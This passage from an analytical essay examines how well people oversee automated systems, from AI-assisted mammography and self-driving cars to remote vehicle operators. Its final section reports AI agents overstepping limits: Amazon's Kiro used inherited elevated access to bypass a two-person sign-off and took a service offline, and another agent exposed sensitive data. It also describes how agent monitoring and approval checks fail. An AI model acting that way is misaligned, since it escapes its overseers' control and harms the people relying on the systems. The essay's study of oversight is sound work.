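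The value of t can be large even when the program does not influence the reader. In the British trial, t was 0.594 − 0.124 = 0.47 when readers saw the program's marks. When they had no marks to influence them, the same difference was 0.571 − 0.140 = 0.43. Nearly all of t therefore came from shared difficulty.

An analyst who overlooked this would predict that a perfect program would cut the readers' miss rate from 24.2% to 12.4%. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because the 15 cancers the program missed were harder to recognise than the other 45, and would still be harder if they were marked. Strigini and colleagues warn about this problem. Dividing the cases into finer classes would reduce it, but would leave fewer cases in each class from which to estimate its rates.

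Readers might also become less attentive as the program improves. Strigini and colleagues thought this unlikely for small improvements, because cancers are so rare in screening that readers wouldn't notice the program missing fewer of them. But this rarity also gives readers little chance to learn which cancers the program tends to miss.

### Readers given wrong output

The British trial contained few cancers that the program missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) ran a follow-up with 60 cases, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty of the cases were cancers, including 20 chosen because the program had failed on them. It had left 9 of these unmarked and marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

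Twenty readers from the original trial examined these cases with the program's output. They missed so many cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without that output. The table gives the share of cancers that each group recalled.

| Cancers | With the program | Without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
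| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

Six experienced readers reviewed these cancers afterwards, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six cancers, the overall rates were 61% with the program and 73% without it, still a significant difference.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Qualifications probably don't explain the result, since 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. But the group with the program also did somewhat worse on cancers that the program marked correctly, and wrong output can't explain that difference.

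A stricter threshold for recall might explain part of the drop. Readers with the program also recalled fewer healthy women, 10% against 14%, although this difference wasn't significant. Taken at face value, these rates give a d′ of 1.3 with the program and 1.5 without it. If d′ had stayed the same, the stricter threshold would have lowered detection from 68% to about 60%, a fall about half as large as the actual one.

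Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The program placed about two marks on an average case, and most were false, so an unmarked mammogram stood out. Relying on the absence of marks is often sensible. Among healthy women whose mammograms the program left unmarked, readers in the British trial wrongly recalled 15.5% when they worked unaided and 9.7% when they could see that there were no marks. But relying on it also makes a cancer easier to dismiss when the program fails to mark it.

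Readers would need to know how much weight to give the program's output, and they may not be good at judging this. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, 28 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from a program's result, its error rates and the prevalence of the disease. Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average. They overestimated even when the program never missed a cancer and had found nothing, which meant that the chance was zero. This is the opposite of being too easily reassured. But the radiologists saw no mammograms and only three specialised in breast imaging, so the experiment is better evidence that people weigh such output badly than that they would overestimate the chance of cancer in a clinic.

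The 2004 results do not predict the harm in ordinary screening either. The program had failed on two-thirds of the cancers in this set, and nobody had warned the readers. To estimate the overall effect in a clinic, an analyst would have to weight each row of the table by how common such cancers are there.

### Weaker and stronger readers

The effect of computer aid can depend on the type of reader as well as the type of case. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed data from the British trial's 50 readers and 180 mammograms. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's ability by their unaided hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. They used regression to estimate how the program changed the chance of recall for each combination of difficulty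 and ability.

The program helped the 44 weaker readers with the 45 easier cancers, raising their detection rate by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It hindered the 6 stronger readers on the 15 difficult cancers, lowering their detection rate by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The stronger readers found about 40% of the difficult cancers unaided and about 26% with the program, slightly below the 29% that the weaker readers found without it.

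Counted in decisions, this means the first group detected roughly 32 more cancers and the second 13 fewer. The original trial had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this was because helpful and harmful effects cancelled out, not because readers ignored the marks.

The harm to strong readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and the second group made only about 90 decisions. They also picked the strongest readers by their unaided scores, some of which must have been partly lucky, so those readers would probably have done worse the second time with or without marks. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because the correlation between ability and detection rate was not significant (p = 0.08), but a non-significant result from only 50 readers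 is weak evidence.

The analysis is still a good reason not to assume the average effect applies to every reader. A clinic with mostly inexperienced staff might benefit from a program that would not help, or would do some harm, in a specialist centre.

### Testing the whole system or modelling its parts

A trial of the whole system avoids many of these difficulties. It compares the cancers missed with and without the program, so its result reflects every way the reader and the program affect each other, even those nobody has thought of.

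The best recent example is the Swedish MASAI trial, reported in *The Lancet* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

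The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result but before the next screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This showed that AI-supported screening wasn't unacceptably worse, but didn't show that it prevented interval cancers.

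Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the standard group (73.8%), but this difference probably overstates how much late diagnosis the AI prevented. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused illness.

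MASAI measured the outcomes that matter to a screening programme, under real conditions and with cancers at their natural frequency. That makes it stronger evidence that the arrangement works in Sweden than any model built from separately estimated rates. It is less clear whether the arrangement would work elsewhere. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told reporters that the AI would need testing in India because equipment there is much more varied and there is no national screening programme. Trials are also slow. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its full results appeared in January 2026, by which time developers could have replaced the software several times.

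An analyst can use a model and existing data to predict the effect of a new mix of cases or a better program, and to identify where improvement would help most. Strigini and colleagues accept that a large change to the program may alter how readers behave and so make the old rates wrong, but they reply that a full trial may not be feasible, and that an analyst can at least put known findings about human behaviour into a model. This is a reasonable defence for predicting modest changes, but such predictions can still be wrong if they assume too much about readers. In the British trial, an analyst who assumed that readers would use the marks properly would have predicted a gain of 10 percentage points, when the marks actually had almost no effect.

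The two approaches work best on the same data. The British trial recorded each reader's decision on each case, with and without the marks, so later researchers could explain its average result. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its results would be easier to apply elsewhere if the organisers also recorded the readers' and the AI's conclusions before either had access to the other's.

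### What readers and AI both miss, 2025 to 2026

Current AI systems perform much better than the early marking programs, but they still tend to miss the cancers that readers miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied one to past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers. The analysis didn't check where the AI had placed its marks, so a high score doesn't show that it had located the cancer.

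A German study appears to show the opposite. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists and an AI independently assess mammograms from 15,356 women. Together they found 115 cancers. The radiologists found 105 of these, and the AI found 102, including 10 that both radiologists had missed. The AI missed 13 that at least one radiologist had found.

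The two also differed in the kinds of cancer they missed. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which AI and readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 millimetres for those the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those the readers missed. A second checker with different weaknesses can find cancers the first misses, but in the German study it also raised the number of cases sent for joint review from 1,403 to 2,264.

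Neither study can show how often readers and AI fail together. The German total contains only cancers that the radiologists or the AI found, and the other study selected cases because of disagreement. If the radiologists and the AI in Germany had missed cancers independently, both would have missed only one or two more (10 × 13 ÷ 92, where 92 is the number both found). But Lehnen and colleagues cite a detection rate of about 70% for the German programme in earlier years. If the radiologists' 105 cancers were 70% of the total, there were about 150, and both missed about 35. This is a rough estimate from older national data, but it is far more than the one or two expected from independent misses.

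The problem can be worse when the second checker sees the first one's opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave radiologists mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings (62%) when the first had missed it, and in 13 of 316 (4%) when the first had found it. Both missed the cancer in 8.7% of readings, five times the product of their average miss rates.

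Some cases are hard for both readers, and the first reader's opinion influences the second. Both effects contribute to that figure, and the experiment can't fully separate them. The results suggest that the influence depends on whether the first reader is a human or an AI. After allowing for whether the first reader was right, second readers were about twice as likely to reach a correct decision when the first reader was an AI, mainly because they rejected more of its false alarms.

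Both checkers miss some cancers because the mammogram doesn't show them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 interval cancers, and the radiologists found no visible sign of cancer in 69% of cases. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a figure of 41% for 46 interval cancers screened with a more detailed, layered type of X-ray. Reviewers who know that a woman later had cancer look harder than a reader in a clinic would, so these percentages may be too low.

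The three-stage formula separates cancers with no visible sign from real failures of detection. If the harm is a late diagnosis and the only evidence is the mammogram, the harm is unavoidable for a cancer with no visible sign. If the Swiss figure of 69% holds for the standard group in MASAI, about 64 of its 93 interval cancers were unavoidable in this sense. Avoidability is then 291 ÷ 355 = 0.82 and detection is 262 ÷ 291 = 0.90. With the 41% figure, avoidability is 0.89 and detection is 0.83. In both cases, even a perfect reader would miss more than a tenth of the cancers, and so would a second checker looking at the same image.

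MRI can reveal cancers that leave no sign on a mammogram, so adding it can raise avoidability as well as detection. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI picked out women who had a high risk of cancer despite a negative mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

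## People supervising cars, ships and aircraft

A mammogram doesn't change while someone reads it, but a person supervising a moving vehicle may have only seconds between the first sign of trouble and a collision. A difference of one second can determine whether anyone could have prevented the collision.

Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, car engineers rate each possible malfunction before a vehicle goes on sale. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how well people could control the outcome. The consultancy Kugler Maag describes this last rating, controllability, as how far people in danger can still avoid injury by reacting in time. Those people are usually average drivers, but they also include pedestrians who could jump out of the way.

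The standard sorts malfunctions into four classes. C0 malfunctions are controllable in general. In class C1 at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm, in C2 at least 90% can, and in C3 fewer than 90% can. Other things being equal, a higher class requires stricter safeguards.

Controllability already includes avoidability, detection and response, so multiplying a controllability of 90% by a separate avoidability rate would count the unavoidable cases twice.

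The classes also assume that someone is driving. People supervising an automated car may have their hands off the wheel and may not be paying attention, so fewer of them would probably avoid the harm. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* reports that engineers are reconsidering the definition because of automated vehicles.

### Whether a competent driver could have avoided it

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems that take over the driving for part of a trip. Such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver avoids it in the same situation.

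The result depends on the analyst's choices. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the detailed settings of the regulation's three scenario types matter, and that how much they matter depends on the driver model and the test criteria. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calculates the probability that a skilled driver cannot avoid a collision, instead of a yes-or-no answer. This probability also depends strongly on the driver model.

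Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its system with a simulated driver whose response times come from people with their eyes on the road. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), changing one parameter makes this driver respond like a faster or slower part of the population. Describing a collision as "avoidable by a competent driver" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst specifies how quickly that driver responds.

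These simulated drivers are never distracted by a phone, so the simulations estimate only avoidability. Estimating how often a real supervisor would detect the danger requires other evidence.

Comparing average collision rates can also hide collisions that a human monitor could prevent. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* points out that an automated car can have a lower collision rate than the simulated driver over a whole category of scenarios and still have collisions that the driver would have avoided.

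### When the available time varies

Suppose a supervisor's response time is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. Hazards leave 2, 4 or 6 seconds to respond, equally often.

| Available time | Responses in time |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 16% |
| 4 s | 84% |
| 6 s | almost 100% |
| All cases | 67% |

An analyst who used only the average available time, 4 seconds, would get 84%. This is too high because two more seconds in the long cases add only 16 percentage points, while two fewer in the short cases subtract 68. As with the guards' response times, the estimate would be too low if the average response took longer than the average time available.

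EASI's method of adding the variances of the two times gives 70% for the original example, which is close enough for most purposes.

The calculation assumes that people respond equally fast however much time they have, but in Waymo's response-time model, response times increase with the time a conflict takes to develop. If average responses took 2, 3 and 4 seconds when 2, 4 and 6 seconds were available, 77% would be in time. Measuring response times only in slow, undemanding situations could therefore make supervisors look worse in emergencies than they are.

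A fixed dividing line between avoidable and unavoidable harm also causes errors when seconds matter. If the reference driver always needs 2.5 seconds, hazards that allow only 2 seconds count as unavoidable, and avoidability is 67%. The supervisor responds in time to 92% of the other hazards, so the product is 61%. This is 5 percentage points too low because it omits harms that the supervisor prevented by responding faster than the reference driver. It is safer to calculate directly from the spread of the time available and the supervisor's response time, and to use the dividing line only to explain where the losses come from.

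### The Tempe crash, second by second

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cabin video, and the times below are from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

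| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, bringing the pedestrian into an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
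| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car had sensed the pedestrian early but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded her earlier positions, so the system couldn't work out that she was walking into its path. The system held back braking for a second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was the main safeguard during that second, but the system didn't alert the operator until the second had passed.

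The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. The lower figure is measured from when the car left the curve, and the higher one from when the radar detected her. The harm was therefore probably avoidable, and detection failed. An analyst who measured the time from when the system recognised the emergency would call the crash unavoidable, and might conclude that a more attentive operator would have made no difference.

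The board's range is also cautious. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left at normal speed. But a braking car travels about half as far in that time as one that keeps its speed. Stopping from 44 mph at the 0.92 g available on that road takes about 70 feet. The car was 243 feet away when it left the curve, so the operator could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking fully, rather than the board's 1.9. The delay in the brakes would slightly reduce the difference.

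Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking would have performed if Uber's system hadn't switched it off. The car would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing down, even without stopping, would have given her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that automatic braking could have saved her when it was too late for most human responses.

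Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She might have been quicker in an obvious emergency, but an alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The share of hazards she would miss could differ from 34%, because it also depends on how long each glance lasts. Someone who looks away often but briefly may still catch most hazards that last 4 seconds, while a single long glance can cover all 4 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency.

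Uber had little data on how common this was. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed cabin videos and found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. But it usually checked videos after someone had reported a problem, and it kept records only of violations. Without knowing how many videos it reviewed, nobody can calculate a violation rate.

### Twenty seconds or sixty

Crashes are poor evidence for response rates because investigators rarely record successful takeovers. Experiments can count both successful and failed ones. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people to supervise simulated ferries from a control room in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. The ferries were virtual copies of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre autonomous passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim, Norway.

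The ferry could avoid one approaching boat by stopping, but in the experiment this put it in the path of a second boat, and the participant had to switch to manual control and steer clear. The researchers varied how long participants had before a collision (20 or 60 seconds), how long they had already been watching (5 or 30 minutes), and whether the system asked them to take over. They also varied the workload, from one ferry in light traffic to three ferries in heavy traffic.

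With 60 seconds available, everybody took over before the collision. With 20 seconds, the share depended on the other conditions.

| 20 seconds available | With a takeover request | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than 10 boats | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats | 75% | 0% |

The average success rate across the eight combinations, including the four with 60 seconds, is 81%. That would be a bad estimate for a busy control room with short deadlines and no takeover requests, where nobody succeeded. The percentages also come from very few trials. If the combination with no successes had four trials, its true success rate could still be about 50%.

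Available time had the clearest effect on whether people took over in time (p < 0.0001), followed by the takeover request (p = 0.007) and workload (p = 0.04). The length of the watch did not significantly affect timeliness, but it did affect how close the boats were at takeover. Half the participants were experienced navigators and half were regular video-game players, and the two groups performed about equally well. Concluding that ferry companies can do without sailors would be risky, because the experiment was small and especially because it simulated only one kind of emergency.

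These response rates are for people who were already paying attention. The researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. A real operator who had stepped away from the screens would do worse.

Cheng and colleagues also measured whether participants took over while both boats were still at a safe distance, which they set at the combined length of the ferry and the boat, about 15 metres. They estimated that takeovers would be timely and at a safe distance in 20% of cases when participants had 20 seconds, and in 69% when they had 60 seconds. They got the first figure by multiplying a 62.5% chance of being in time by a 31% chance of being at a safe distance. This is correct only if the 31% is a share of timely takeovers. If it is a share of all trials, the calculation counts lateness twice and the estimate should be 31%.

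Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took control, and another three ended in a collision even though the participant had taken control.

### Pilots who follow the alert, and pilots who don't

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its benefit depends on whether pilots comply, and analysts often express that benefit as a risk ratio, the chance of a collision with the system divided by the chance without it.

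In an invented example, the alert prevents 90% of collisions if the pilot follows it, so the risk ratio with full compliance is 0.1. If pilots follow it in only 70% of cases and otherwise fly as they would have done without it, the ratio is:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

The system then prevents 63% of collisions instead of 90%. If a third of the non-compliant pilots turn the wrong way and double their risk, the ratio rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.47. Counting every failure to comply as "no response" would miss this added risk.

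The risk ratio depends on compliance in encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, which may not be 70%. Pilots might ignore an alert because they can see the other aircraft and have good reason to think it will pass safely. If compliance is 70% over all alerts but 90% in the dangerous encounters, the risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. But if pilots are watching the wrong aircraft, compliance may be lowest when they most need the alert. Recordings of everyday alerts mostly show encounters that would have ended safely anyway, so they may not be enough to tell which is true.

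### A standard for the time people need

Aircraft certification includes assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah explain that US guidance has test pilots wait before correcting a malfunction, to allow 1 second for detection and 3 seconds for reaction. They trace the 3 seconds to a 1968 circular. Unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. Autopilots have also become more reliable since 1968, so pilots may watch them less closely.

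Sherry and Bashatah want manufacturers to establish the range of times available for responding to each hazard, instead of using fixed delays, and to show that people can almost always respond in time. The response time would include detecting the problem, acting on it and waiting for the machine to react. They suggest accepting a design only if the response is late in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

The proposed limit would be a much stricter test. An aircraft that leaves the pilot 5 seconds to respond passes if the pilot always takes 4. If 4 seconds is only the average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, 16% of responses are late, and the aircraft would have to leave about 7.1 seconds to meet the limit. It would have to leave even more if response times have a long tail, as Sherry and Bashatah expect when automation unexpectedly hands back control.

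Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence would also take about 3,000 trials without a late response. Sherry and Bashatah propose computer simulation, with an AI model helping to turn user manuals into lists of steps. When they tried this with Anthropic's Claude, the steps lacked the trigger for the operator to act. Simulation could reveal designs that plainly leave too little time, but it can't show that the failure rate is below 0.1% unless the response times fed into it are reliable at the extremes.

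Their preliminary car data illustrate another difficulty, which is that crash records leave out the collisions that drivers prevented. They examined 10 rear-end crashes and judged that intervention was impossible in 7, because avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. In the other 3, the driver should have braked harder. Avoidability among these crashes is therefore 30%, but if drivers had also prevented 90 similar crashes, it would be 93%. The estimate also depends on the 0.7 g limit, and the car in Tempe could brake at 0.92 g.

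### One operator and several vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles want one remote operator to watch several of them. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, write that the number of vehicles per operator, network delay and poor visibility through cameras could affect performance. The vehicles can often stop safely by themselves, which gives the operator more time. Companies may therefore assign operators only to problems that aren't urgent, but Correa-Jullian and colleagues warn that urgent and non-urgent problems can't always be clearly separated in real traffic.

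Even a short network delay matters when the problem is urgent. In the earlier example with 2, 4 or 6 seconds available, a 1-second delay would reduce the share of timely responses from 67% to 50%.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested the less urgent kind of supervision. Its 24 participants each watched video from 3, 5, 7 and 9 automated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. They had to identify stuck vehicles and assign them to another operator. Each vehicle displayed a message explaining why it had stopped and a timer showing for how long. After 10 seconds, its border normally turned amber.

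In Bogg and Birrell's study, participants intervened more often without the amber alert, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more stuck vehicles without it. In signal detection terms, the alert seems to have made people stricter about intervening, perhaps because it reassured them that the vehicle had detected that it was stopped. However, the researchers removed the alert only for the last event on one vehicle in each trial, so timing could explain some of the difference.

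Participants sent help in 92% of cases when the vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone in 94% of cases when it didn't. The 92% measures how people respond to requests, so it would overestimate how well they handle failures that the vehicle doesn't detect. If a vehicle requested help in 80% of its failures and operators intervened in 6% of the rest, they would intervene in about 75% of all failures (0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.06). The 6% is a guess based on ordinary stops, and people might do better with a real failure that looked unusual.

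The experiment also made problems far more common than a company would want on the road. Each vehicle had a stop designed to prompt an intervention about every 10 minutes, so a person watching nine vehicles saw one almost every minute. Since people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, the results may not apply to shifts with few problems. Participants only had to hand the vehicle to someone else, so the experiment didn't measure whether help would have arrived in time.

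One operator can also receive two requests at once. If each vehicle needs attention 1% of the time, independently of the others, an operator helping one of three vehicles has a 2% chance that another also needs help. With nine vehicles, the chance is about 8%. But a closed road or a network failure could stop all nine at once, leaving the operator with nine requests. The average workload would not reflect this risk, which a company could reduce by keeping extra staff on call.

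*In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation* (Forrest, Head and colleagues, 2022) recommends recording the time between a vehicle's request for help and the operator's action. It notes that nobody has yet determined what delay is acceptable, and that the limit will differ between kinds of operation. A vehicle stranded on a busy road is in much more danger than one stopped in a warehouse. The paper also recommends recording cases in which the operator should have intervened but didn't. A company needs both records, because operators can respond quickly to requests and still miss every failure that the vehicle doesn't report.

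## People overseeing AI agents, 2024 to 2026

AI agents often fail without reporting it. They also take more and more actions that someone might need to stop. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

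To prevent harm from such an action, something has to record or display the activity. If there is too much for people to read, a software monitor has to flag the action. A person then has to recognise that it needs intervention and stop it before it does damage. In the three-stage formula, recording, flagging and recognition are part of detection, while stopping the action successfully depends on avoidability and timely response.

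### Approval, live watching and review

An agent that needs approval waits for an answer before it acts, so a person who recognises the danger has time to refuse. Detection is the weak point, because the person must notice what is wrong with a request that may look like the previous fifty.

When a person monitors an agent live, the agent continues unless the person interrupts it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer, notes that people must be able to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. They have to do both in the time available, which was nine seconds or less in the PocketOS deletion.

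A reviewer who reads the record afterwards can take as long as necessary, which should help detection. But the action has already taken effect, so avoidability limits how much harm review can prevent. A reviewer can still catch a defect in unreleased code or keep an agent from repeating a mistake, but can't recall data the agent has already sent.

Approval protects people only if the agent can't act without it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

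Refusing an agent's request stops only that action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, points out that an agent may reach the same goal another way. That is often helpful, but not if the person objected to the goal. Counting every refusal as a prevented harm would therefore overestimate the response rate.

### The conditions for monitoring and intervention

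The framework by Gaube and colleagues sets three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The examples in the table apply them to a coding agent.

| Process | Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The right information is available in time | The log omits commands run by a second agent |
| Monitoring | The person detects the relevant sign | A deletion command is the 200th line on the screen |
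| Monitoring | The person interprets it correctly | The person takes the live database for a test copy |
| Intervention | The person is able to act | Only a colleague has permission to stop the agent |
| Intervention | An intervention is available and workable | Stopping the agent halfway would leave the system unusable |

The two processes depend on each other. Gaube and colleagues count a correct understanding of the situation as part of the ability to act, and that understanding comes from monitoring. Someone who misreads the first sign of a problem may therefore also choose the wrong intervention. Intervening can also be disruptive, so a person with only a vague suspicion may hesitate to stop an agent hours into a task.

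The framework also separates oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt individual actions, while systemic overseers, such as developers, look for patterns over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. The measure of effectiveness has to match the layer, because a developer's review of past failures comes too late to prevent them but may greatly reduce the number of future ones.

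Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template helps find missing conditions for oversight but gives no success rates. None of the four cases involved a general-purpose agent. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI systems interact.

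### Whether anyone sees the activity

Recording everything an agent does can cost too much. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical, and the records may be spread across several companies that don't share them. Even a company with the records may be slow to notice a problem. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

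Software monitors reduce how much people have to read, but they cost money and raise false alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than low-stakes ones, such as an agent that summarises meeting notes. They point out that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of a filter on its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a check that needs little computing on every output, and a more demanding check only on the outputs that the first one flagged. This makes wide coverage more practical, but the second check can't catch anything that the first one misses.

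Users can also switch off the requests that show them an action for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

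*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports must involve both problems, since the two groups add up to more than 105.

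These reports are voluntary, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm. But they show that an analyst needs to know how many risky actions produce an approval request at all, because a study of how carefully people answer requests doesn't cover actions that run without one.

### What approval rates mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

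The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would match the 97% approval rate but catch only 3% of the dangerous requests. To tell such reviewers apart, an analyst needs to know how often each refuses dangerous requests.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The company's auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

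| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. So asking them to approve every command the classifier allowed would have raised the total share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% may be too low for people working on their own projects, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But it could also be too high, because they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The result is still much better evidence of poor detection than the approval rate is, and a modest bias would not account for a gap of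 75 percentage points.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in Mackworth's observers, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request. Fatigue probably explains some of the decline, but perhaps not all.

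Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

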